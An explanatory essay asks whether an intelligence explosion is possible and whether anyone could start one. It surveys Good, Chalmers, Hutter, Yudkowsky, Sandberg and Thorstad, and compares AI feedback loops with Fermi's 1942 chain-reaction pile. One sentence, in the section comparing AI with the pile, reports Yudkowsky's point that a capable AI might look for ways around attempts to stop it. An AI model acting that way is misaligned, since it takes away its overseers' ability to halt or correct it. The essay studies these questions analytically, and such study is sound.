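# Whether an intelligence explosion could be started: possibility, feasibility and the conditions for a technological singularity

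## The difference between a possible intelligence explosion and one that someone could start

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones, and capability rises faster and faster over many rounds. It is the best-known version of a technological singularity, a point at which technological change accelerates beyond control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers were discussing such ideas by the mid-twentieth century. Economists and AI companies now discuss them too, because AI systems have begun to do some of the work of AI research.

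An intelligence explosion could be possible without anyone being able to start one. Starting one would require a method, someone with the means to carry it out, and a feedback loop strong enough to keep going once it has begun. The two claims are easy to confuse, but a strong argument that an explosion is possible may give almost no support to the claim that someone could start one.

### Good's argument

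The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

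The first step holds up fairly well. If people built the machine, and it is a far better designer than people are, it can presumably design something better than itself. But an explosion does not "unquestionably" follow, because the definition doesn't fix how much better the next machine will be. Suppose the first successor gains 10 points on some scale of ability, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better one, without end, yet the total gain never exceeds 20 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a bottleneck weakens the self-improvement loop.

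Good's argument also assumes that the ultraintelligent machine already exists. In the 1965 paper, he offered a theory of how brains store meaning and guessed that a very large artificial neural network would be enough to build one, but he warned at the outset that "no blueprint will be suggested". He had come closer to a plan three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). There he proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to reach that of a human baby, and a little more again to reach that of the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The hard part of the plan is building the first machine, with the intelligence of a lizard, and Good had only loose suggestions for how to do that.

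In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he said only that it was more probable than not within the twentieth century. He was nearly certain that the machine, if built, would lead to an explosion, and moderately confident that it would be built, but he had no worked-out method for building it.

### What people mean by "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement"

Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes writers who use "singularity" for different things. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the word, meant the point where "our old models must be discarded" because minds greater than ours have arrived. The economist Robin Hanson meant a break in the growth trend, after which the world economy, which now doubles in about 15 years, would double in a week to a month. The economist William Nordhaus used the word for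 economic growth above 20 percent a year. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used the plural "singularities" for growth without bound, including the case where output reaches infinity at a finite date.

These do not always occur together. An economy growing at a steady 21 percent a year would pass Nordhaus's test but never reach infinity, and Vinge's singularity could arrive with a superhuman machine that never improved itself. From here on, "technological singularity" keeps its wide, loose sense, and "mathematical singularity" means only a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for that infinite case. The looser meaning given at the start is more useful here because no physical quantity reaches infinity and a finite explosion would still matter. In 1962, Good used "explosive" to mean only progress far faster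 than any science had ever seen.

"Recursive self-improvement" causes more confusion, because people now apply it to current events. Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found three uses of the term. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use it for any feedback in which AI's abilities help make better AI. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it in *When AI builds itself* to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet".

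Full autonomy and faster-than-exponential growth can each occur without the other, though people often assume they go together. A fully autonomous system could produce the shrinking gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 points described above. A laboratory full of people could also be part of a loop that speeds up with every round, if they check and adopt the AI's contributions quickly enough. The term "recursive self-improvement" is therefore used here in its weakest sense, for any loop in which AI contributes to building better AI, however strong the loop is and however much humans still do. Most of the disagreement is about something stronger, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up through the loop alone, with no growth in computing power or human staff.

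Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what "self" refers to, and argues that a closed loop with no way to change direction behaves like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines the "self" as the whole system that produces the next model, including researchers, laboratories and computers as well as the current model. This settles the meaning of the word but doesn't resolve Salvaggio's worry, because something inside the wider system still has to tell good ideas from bad ones, and humans now supply much of that judgement.

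### What goes round the loop

A modern AI model is made by training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, and inference compute is the amount needed to run the model afterwards. If AI systems are doing research, inference compute limits how many of them can run at once and how long each can work on a problem. Laboratories also use a large share of their chips for experiments to find out which new ideas work.

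Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training compute needed to match it by a factor of about 700, or by half roughly every nine months. Most of the interest in an intelligence explosion concerns algorithmic efficiency, because a company can improve its algorithms without waiting for a new chip factory.

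Feedback strength is the extent to which an improvement now speeds up later improvement. If a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of further discovery by more than 1%, with chips and staff held fixed, growth accelerates. If it raises the pace by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it raises it by less, the growth rate falls. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, this feedback works in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms make AI more capable, which then helps with the research. The strength of the feedback through AI is the product of the strengths of the links in that chain.

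As an example with invented numbers, suppose the direct effect of past discoveries is 0.3, a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable speeds up discovery by 0.8%. The total is 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.7, which is below 1, so the process dies out. If AI's usefulness to research doubles, from 0.8 to 1.6, the total becomes 1.1 and the same kind of loop sustains itself.

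### Four claims

When someone says that an intelligence explosion "could happen", they may be making any of these claims:

1. Nothing in logic, physics or the nature of intelligence rules it out.
2. Some path leads to it from the present state of the world, whether or not anyone knows the path.
3. A known method exists that a particular actor could carry out with a fair chance of success.
4. The process has begun.

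A person can grant that nothing rules the explosion out and still deny that any path leads there. Perhaps machines above a certain level could improve themselves indefinitely, while humans, and every machine that humans are able to build, fall short of that level. A ball would roll down the far side of a hill perfectly well even if nobody could push it to the top. Good's argument gives no help here, since it starts at the top of the hill. (The philosopher David Chalmers wrote an argument in 2010 that tries to close this gap.)

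Good's position in 1965 shows that someone can believe there is a way to start an intelligence explosion without knowing what it is. He thought that people would probably find the way within 35 years, but said openly that he had no plan to offer. Medical researchers can similarly be confident that a disease has a cure before they know what the cure is.

Evidence that somebody could start an intelligence explosion is not evidence that one is under way. Whoever knows how to start one may have no reason to, may be afraid to, or may just not have tried it yet.

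Some people now say that it is under way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but described the change as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. If that description is right, the change falls short of an intelligence explosion as defined above, which requires the growth rate to keep rising rather than stay constant as it does on an exponential curve.

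### What it takes for something to be feasible

The claim about a known method is the hardest of the four to pin down, and political philosophers' work on what it means to call a reform infeasible is useful here. Southwood shows in *The feasibility issue* why two obvious tests fail. Possibility is too weak a test, because no law of nature stops one person from eradicating poverty alone, yet nobody would call that feasible. Requiring that an outcome be likely is too strict, since Australia could easily invade Tuvalu but almost certainly will not.

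Southwood and Geoffrey Brennan therefore proposed in 2007 that an outcome is feasible for someone if they would be reasonably likely to succeed were they to try. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turned this into a matter of degree:

feasibility of an outcome = probability of the outcome, given the best action open to the agent

Whether someone could start an intelligence explosion depends on who they are and when they try. In Lawford-Smith's example, a fruit-pickers' union can harvest all of a vineyard's grapes before they go bad, but a lone picker can't, however hard she works. Hard constraints, such as the laws of physics or the absolute limit of a budget, rule out an action. Soft constraints, such as an unfriendly political system, only lower its chances. An agent's own reluctance doesn't count against feasibility, though other people's reluctance does.

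For AI, this means an intelligence explosion could be feasible for a company with a hundred thousand advanced chips but infeasible for a university department that had read all the same papers. It could also be infeasible for both this year but feasible for the company in three years. If the company could start one but refuses to, it remains feasible for the company. The odds drop if regulators would step in or suppliers would withhold the chips.

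Southwood also describes an objection to judging feasibility only by whether someone would succeed if they tried. Suppose a champion swimmer is so afraid of jellyfish that he can't enter the water to save someone. He would succeed if he tried, but he can't try. Philosophers disagree about whether the rescue is feasible. The same doubt could arise about an organisation whose rules and internal divisions prevented it from making a serious attempt, but the simple test is good enough for most purposes.

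The philosophers also distinguish between accessibility and stability. An outcome is accessible if someone can bring it about, and stable if it then lasts. An AI feedback loop has starting conditions, mainly AI systems able to do the research and computers to run them on. It also has sustaining conditions, which must hold in every round for each improvement to provide more than enough research capability to produce the next. Meeting only the starting conditions leads to a burst of progress that dies down.

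### The chain reaction, from idea to working pile

In nuclear physics, all these stages have dates. In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus does not repel it. Szilard realised that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons would keep doubling, and a large enough lump of the element would release energy on an industrial scale.

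Szilard had worked out that a chain reaction would sustain itself if each neutron absorbed released more than one new neutron, but he did not know which element would do this. When he filed for a patent in 1934, he suspected beryllium. He later had some hope for indium, but that failed too. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, to say that there seemed no need to maintain it. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had shown that each split releases more than one neutron on average.

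In 1933 a chain reaction was possible, and a path to it existed, since there was uranium in the ground. Szilard was right about both, but a chain reaction was not yet feasible for him or anyone else. The case also shows a gap in Lawford-Smith's formula. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium in 1934 and split nuclei without recognising it, so people were physically able to do the right experiments. Read literally, "the best action open to the agent" includes an action that would work even if nobody has any reason to choose it, just as anyone can open a safe by happening to dial the right numbers. The test of what would happen if somebody tried works better, because Szilard did try, with the wrong elements, and failed. Feasibility therefore has to include a method that the actor knows about.

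After 1939 the obstacles were more ordinary. Physicists needed money, tonnes of very pure graphite and uranium, and measurements of k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by causing further fissions. Fermi's team built small piles that could not sustain a reaction and measured how far short they fell. An early pile, at Columbia University in 1941, implied a k of about 0.87.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes what happened next. The full-sized pile stood in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that it would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, so his team inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, before adding the 57th. On 2 December 1942 they drew out one rod in short stages, and each time the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon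 Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted the count would now keep climbing. It did. With k at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings had increased it by a factor of about 16,000.

Stray neutrons are always starting chains in uranium, but the readings level off because every chain dies out when k is below 1. One stray neutron leads on average to a total of 1 + k + k² + … neutrons, which equals 1/(1 − k). The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, so the readings can rise a great deal while the pile is still unable to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi needed 57 layers to sustain a chain that any stray neutron could start.

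The doubling time depended on the roughly 0.6% of fission neutrons that arrive late. Without them k would have been 0.9946, which is below 1, so each round of the reaction could not grow until they arrived. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the prompt neutrons, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast. So k determines whether a reaction grows, but its speed also depends heavily on how long each round takes, which for AI is called the generation time.

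### How far the comparison with AI goes

Much of this also applies to AI research. Burtsev defines a reproduction number for it that corresponds to k. This number is the boost that better AI gives to further research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing and reaches the next system, and divided by the rate at which progress is getting harder. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1.

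It follows that no particular level of intelligence marks the threshold, and that fast progress is weak evidence of having crossed it. In Burtsev's basic model, extra money, staff and chips speed up development without changing the reproduction number, much as a stronger source of stray neutrons raises the neutron count in a nuclear pile that still can't sustain a chain reaction. A system just above the threshold may also look the same at first as one just below it.

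The comparison with Fermi's pile is weakest on prediction. Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to predict the layer at which the pile would sustain a chain reaction. Yudkowsky, who uses the pile as a simple illustration and not as an argument by analogy, points out that nobody understands the space of possible thinking algorithms that well. The closest equivalent to Fermi's small test piles is estimating the strength of the feedback loop from current data. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, in a calculation they call rough, that the loop is below the threshold but getting stronger.

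The pile's k barely changed in 28 minutes, but the AI number changes over time, since research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Burtsev shows that a loop's number can rise above 1, making progress fast for a while, then fall below 1 as a line of research nears exhaustion, until a new approach opens up more room. A single number may also not be enough to describe the loop. Neutrons are interchangeable, but an AI system might become superb at making code run faster and stay mediocre at choosing which questions to study, so the loop would be strong in one part of the work and stuck in another. Yudkowsky adds that an AI could be harder to stop than the pile, because a capable AI pursuing a goal might look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium does not push the control rod back out.

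People who accept the comparison can still disagree about which stage AI has reached. If AI is where nuclear research was in 1941, the method is known (hand more and more of AI research to AI) and what remains is scale and measurement. If it is where nuclear research was in 1933, something necessary is still missing. Anthropic concedes that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that getting past this could take a new idea, though the company thinks such a stall unlikely.

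The process can begin without anyone knowing how to start it. About two billion years ago, at Oklo in present-day Gabon, groundwater seeped into a rich seam of uranium and slowed the neutrons enough to set off a chain reaction. It ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years, and French scientists found its traces in 1972. The four claims are therefore not strictly ordered, because "it has begun" can be true when "somebody knows how to start it" is false.

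Something similar could happen across a whole field. In Burtsev's model, every laboratory can be below the threshold while the field as a whole is above it. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's work through published papers, shared tools and people changing jobs. The pair then has a reproduction number of 1.1, although neither laboratory started an explosion or could have started one alone. Southwood raises the same difficulty about politics, where a country's only realistic prospect of democracy may be a slow evolution that no person or group can bring about. In such a case, the outcome can happen even though there may be no good answer to whom it was feasible for.

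## Philosophical arguments that a way to start one exists

Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every human mind, and it leaves open whether people could build one. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, tried to supply the missing steps in *The Singularity* (2010). His argument starts from the present day and ends with machines far beyond human intelligence. If it succeeds, a path from here to an intelligence explosion exists, whether or not anybody knows it yet.

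### Three steps to superintelligence

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Since people now use "AI" for much weaker systems too, "human-level AI" is a clearer name for the lowest level. The argument then goes:

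1. Unless a "defeater" gets in the way, human-level AI will arrive before long.
2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
4. Barring defeaters, then, the world will have superintelligence before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these loose limits to make the conclusion easier to defend. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

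A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or an effective ban on AI research would be a defeater. Chalmers keeps the term narrow because, if it covered everything that could prevent superintelligence, his conclusion would only be the trivial claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Permanent ignorance of how to build the machine is therefore not a defeater, because it would mean that people lack the ability, and the first premise would be false. So Chalmers has to show that people, and later machines, have the necessary ability at every step.

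### Why human-level AI should be possible

One of his arguments is based on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The brain appears to be a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and scientists keep getting better at simulating biological machines. A good enough simulation of a human brain would behave as intelligently as a human.

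J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond anything a computer program can do. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but adds that even if they were right, engineers could build a device that uses whatever unusual physical process the brain relies on. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine might imitate intelligent behaviour without understanding anything. Their objection hardly matters here, because a machine that behaved like a superintelligence would transform the world even without understanding. Chalmers sees little evidence that the mind is partly non-physical and impossible to copy, but doesn't rule it out.

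His other reason is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that human existence proves evolution can produce intelligence but is poor evidence about how much luck that took. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, any beings able to wonder about it will live on a planet where it did. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), a response to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rested his case mainly on emulation.

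### Extendible methods

Chalmers argues from human-level AI to AI+ using the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, people will soon improve the method and get a more intelligent system. This follows from the definition, so the argument for this step depends only on whether human-level AI will come from an extendible method.

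Some methods of making intelligence are not extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that better sex would not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because improving an emulation makes it a closer copy, and a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Engineers would still have to find a way to AI+, though running the copy faster, running thousands of copies together, or using them to study how brains work might help.

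Natural evolution doesn't provide an extendible method either. Yudkowsky quotes an estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms lived before humans appeared, and nobody can rerun that process with improved settings. Chalmers does expect artificial evolution, in which a computer varies and selects programs, to be extendible once it has produced human-level AI, but getting that far is difficult. In 2013, Yudkowsky noted that artificial evolution could design interesting radio antennas but was nowhere near designing a spider's brain.

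So the two arguments that best support the possibility of human-level AI do not provide a method for going beyond it. Machine learning is a much better candidate for such a method, and Chalmers listed it among the likely ones. An engineer who has trained a model can get a better one by changing the learning algorithm and training for longer. AI companies have been doing this for years, and it produced the large gains in algorithmic efficiency since GPT-2.

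The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument needs only a small extension, enough to get past the human level. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to think of new and better methods. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that people hoping to start an explosion would need to know only the first method and would rely on machines to find each later one in time.

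### The proportionality thesis

The last step, from AI+ to AI++, is Good's reasoning in a stricter form. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and suppose AI₁ is better by some ratio δ. If every system can create a successor that is better by at least the same ratio, then after n rounds:

intelligence of AIₙ ≥ δⁿ × intelligence of AI₀

If each round raises intelligence by 10%, intelligence grows a hundredfold after 49 rounds. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, the gains can shrink each round until progress levels off, as in the series of 10, 5 and 2.5 points described earlier.

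The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present it, complained on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published article does define them, though only by comparison with humans and mice. It also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. That version needs only a self-amplifying ability G, such as programming, and another ability H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If systems that are better at G can create systems that are proportionately better still at G, and enough G always brings more H, then both will explode.

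Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some class of systems, not for every possible mind. It must hold in that class for long enough, perhaps a hundred rounds, and people must be able to build the first member of the class.

His evidence for it is thin. He observes that Alan Turing seems only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes two good criticisms of this. First, it is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer. If design ability is what counts, Turing's lead over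 the average person was probably large.

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody of Good's argument that he had heard from a teacher in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, presumably because human brains limit what even the best teaching can achieve. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so any reason to find Good's argument more convincing must come from facts about machines.

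### What could prevent it

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three kinds. In structural obstacles, no ability amplifies itself strongly enough. In correlation obstacles, one does, but nothing else of interest grows with it. In defeaters, the abilities exist but go unused. Most of these obstacles clearly concern either possibility or feasibility, though Chalmers did not sort them that way.

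| Obstacle | What goes wrong | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of intelligence (structural) | Nothing much more intelligent than humans can exist | Possibility |
| Failure of takeoff (structural) | More intelligent systems could exist, but humans cannot build them | Feasibility |
| Diminishing returns (structural) | Each round brings a smaller gain than the last | Possibility if this is true of every design, otherwise feasibility |
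| Weak correlation | Machines become superb at one thing, such as programming, and little else improves | Possibility of an explosion that matters |
| Disaster (defeater) | War or an accident halts research | Feasibility |
| Shortage of resources (defeater) | Energy, money or materials run out | Feasibility, unless physics sets the limit |
| Active prevention (defeater) | Governments or other AI systems block the work | Feasibility |
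| Disinclination (defeater) | Whoever could do it would rather not | Neither, for that actor |

Chalmers considers disinclination and active prevention the most likely reasons an explosion might not happen. He finds it hard to believe that evolution has recently brought humans close to the upper limit of intelligence, and he thinks diminishing returns are the most serious structural obstacle.

He admits in a footnote that the line between lacking an ability and being unable to use it is blurry, and that resource limits could count as either. This ambiguity matters little to whether superintelligence will ever arrive, but it matters a great deal to feasibility, as with the university department that has read the right papers but lacks the chips.

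### Faster or more intelligent?

One argument for a singularity relies on gains in speed alone, with no gain in intelligence. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff asked what would happen if the designers of computers ran on computers themselves. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, as the designers experience it. The first doubling takes two years, but the designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. After four years, speed would be infinite. Physical limits would stop this series early, though perhaps not before machines had become extremely fast.

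Hutter argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that such a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) illustrates this with computer scientist Toby Walsh's example that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, imagines a society of minds in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, except that the world outside appears to slow down. People outside see activity that is too fast to follow and eventually looks like noise. If the extra power is used to add minds instead, each mind is as intelligent as before. The society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but this might not continue as more minds are added.

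If a mind speeds up but its surroundings do not, it can think for longer about each thing it observes, so its decisions should improve. But it receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking, and there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. An AI researcher waiting for the result of an experiment is in this position.

Chalmers accepted much of this but thought the distinction less important in practice. A being that could do in one second what took hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists years would be far above humans, whether one called it fast or intelligent. That seems right about the consequences, but the distinction still matters for the feedback loop. Faster machines speed up the thinking that research requires, but not the waiting for things in the outside world, such as new chip factories.

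Hutter also thought an explosion implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms, but he gave little argument for this. His view would rule out what people now call a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration from better algorithms alone. Fixed hardware does limit what the best possible program could do, but nobody knows how far below that limit current programs are.

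Intelligence may have an upper limit. In a world where the only activity is noughts and crosses, a child can learn perfect play, and nothing could be more intelligent than that. Perfect play exists in chess too, though no practical computer can work it out. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed a general measure of intelligence, which gives every agent a score between 0 and 1 for how well it achieves goals, averaged over all possible environments with more weight on simple ones. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. An upper limit on the score need not rule out an explosion, because as a score I approaches 1, 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity, and the mathematics doesn't determine which of the two is the true measure of intelligence. Hutter doubts that humans are near the upper limit, though he can't exclude it.

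### How capable the first machine must be

Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass every human at every intellectual task. Yudkowsky argued that an explosion requires far less, and tried to work out the minimum.

Natural selection has no foresight or understanding, yet it produced humans by trying a vast number of organisms. Human AI researchers are far cleverer designers but try very few designs. By 2013 neither had set off an intelligence explosion. An AI might fall between them, making cruder improvements than a human researcher but many more of them, and searching much more efficiently than natural selection. It could also use each improvement immediately to look for the next, whereas natural selection could not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan the next mutation.

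Yudkowsky's upper bound on the ability needed to start an intelligence explosion is a machine as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running very fast in many copies and working on computer science. If that machine could not build something better than itself, people couldn't either. He guesses that the threshold is well below this and well above an improved version of the programs that existed in 2013, though he says this guess rests mostly on ignorance.

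The threshold may be high. An AI may contribute almost nothing to its own improvement until it can do computer science about as well as a person, in which case human researchers have to do nearly all the work of getting it to that point. A mouse would probably do no better than chance at redesigning the brains of mice. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code, but repeating this doesn't keep improving it.

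These bounds are useful for judging the starting conditions, but Yudkowsky derives them by assuming that an explosion is possible. To decide whether it is, he asks about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains each time it uses its intelligence to obtain better algorithms or more computing power. The AI then reinvests that gain in the same way.

He describes three possibilities. In the "intelligence fizzle", an effort of w brings a return of only log(w). With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work brings a return of 6, and reinvesting those 6 units leaves the return at 6 to five decimal places. In the "intelligence combustion", returns are just large enough to sustain growth, as they have been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate. In the "intelligence explosion", returns are much larger and come quickly, because the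 AI can rewrite its own software without waiting for anyone to build a factory.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for believing in an intelligence explosion comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains apparently did not become drastically harder. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. Even a careful version would be about mutation and selection acting on brains, and it is unclear how much of that applies to engineers or AI systems that improve software.

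### Sandberg's seven limits

In about 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg came away from a workshop on intelligence explosions struck by how confident people were about the speed of self-improvement, in both directions. He listed seven things that might limit it:

- the rate of economic growth
- the availability of investment
- the need to gather information through experiments
- the complexity of software
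- the hardware required, compared with the hardware available
- bandwidth, or how much data the parts of a system can exchange
- delays because signals cannot travel faster than light

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argued that none of the seven was likely to be a serious bottleneck. On growth and investment, they said that once a machine could do AI research as well as people, governments and companies would pay whatever it cost, much as the United States paid for the Apollo programme. The field was short of money when they wrote this. It no longer is, even without such a machine, so this part of their reply looks strong.

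Their answer on experiments is less secure. They agree that some processes, such as pregnancy, cannot be hurried. But they suggest that a sufficiently clever experimenter might avoid many delays, for instance by learning what it needs from tiny experiments instead of waiting for a full-sized silicon crystal to grow. They concede that nobody can know in advance how often this would work.

They thought it mattered whether the first such machine would need a supercomputer. If it did, the world might manage to build hundreds more, but not a million within a couple of years, and the machine might take five years to double its intelligence. If it ran on ordinary computers, doubling might take two months. Bandwidth and light-speed delays limit how large and fast a single mind can become, so they probably affect how far an explosion could go more than whether one could start.

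Two features of their case make it easier to defend. They count a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence as an explosion even if it takes a century, so a limit that only slows the rise can't refute them. They also start from a machine that is as good as the best humans and understands its own design, and set aside whether anyone can build it. They regard that self-understanding as the one absolute prerequisite, which is probably too strict. Chalmers answered a similar demand from another critic by pointing out that machine learning can produce a capable system without anyone having a full theory of how it works. The same could be true when a machine does the training.

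### Thorstad's case against

Unlike most earlier sceptics, Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human-level general intelligence. But he denies that anyone has good reason to expect their intelligence to keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond that of humans.

This growth assumption is strong. In a model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Past acceleration is a poor guide to whether such growth will happen. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026, but the population is now only a little over eight billion. Thorstad concludes that people who make the growth assumption need to provide unusually strong evidence for it, and he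 gives four more specific reasons for doubt.

He begins with the fact that good ideas become harder to find, just as fish become harder to catch in a pond that is never restocked, because the easy ones go first. He cites chips as an example, where keeping up the usual pace of improvement took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problem itself, so it will affect AI researchers as much as human ones.

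Diminishing returns would slow an explosion but need not prevent it, because the research effort grows too. Suppose each doubling of AI ability requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, but also doubles the amount of work that AI can do. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, so progress accelerates even though ideas get harder to find. If each doubling required three times as much work, progress would slow down. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds this into an economic model and finds that automating research tasks offsets diminishing returns and also helps discoveries in one field speed up research in others. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from data on software that the feedback could be strong enough to cause an explosion.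 Thorstad treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt, and does not say that they rule out an explosion.

Thorstad's next reason is that bottlenecks limit overall speed. If nine tenths of a process can become infinitely fast but the last tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects intelligence to rise a thousandfold in days. It is less of a problem for milder claims, since making AI research ten times faster would still be an enormous change. Researchers would also work on the bottleneck and might find a way round it.

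He adds that physical limits eventually end every period of rapid growth, as is happening with chips now that transistors are approaching the size of atoms. Chalmers and Hutter agree that such limits exist but disagree with Thorstad about how soon they would matter. None of the three can calculate how far present AI systems are from these limits.

His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements. But the scale used to measure improvement makes a large difference. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning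 by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad reasonably invites his opponents to propose a better measure of intelligence, but his own figures depend just as much on the choice of measure.

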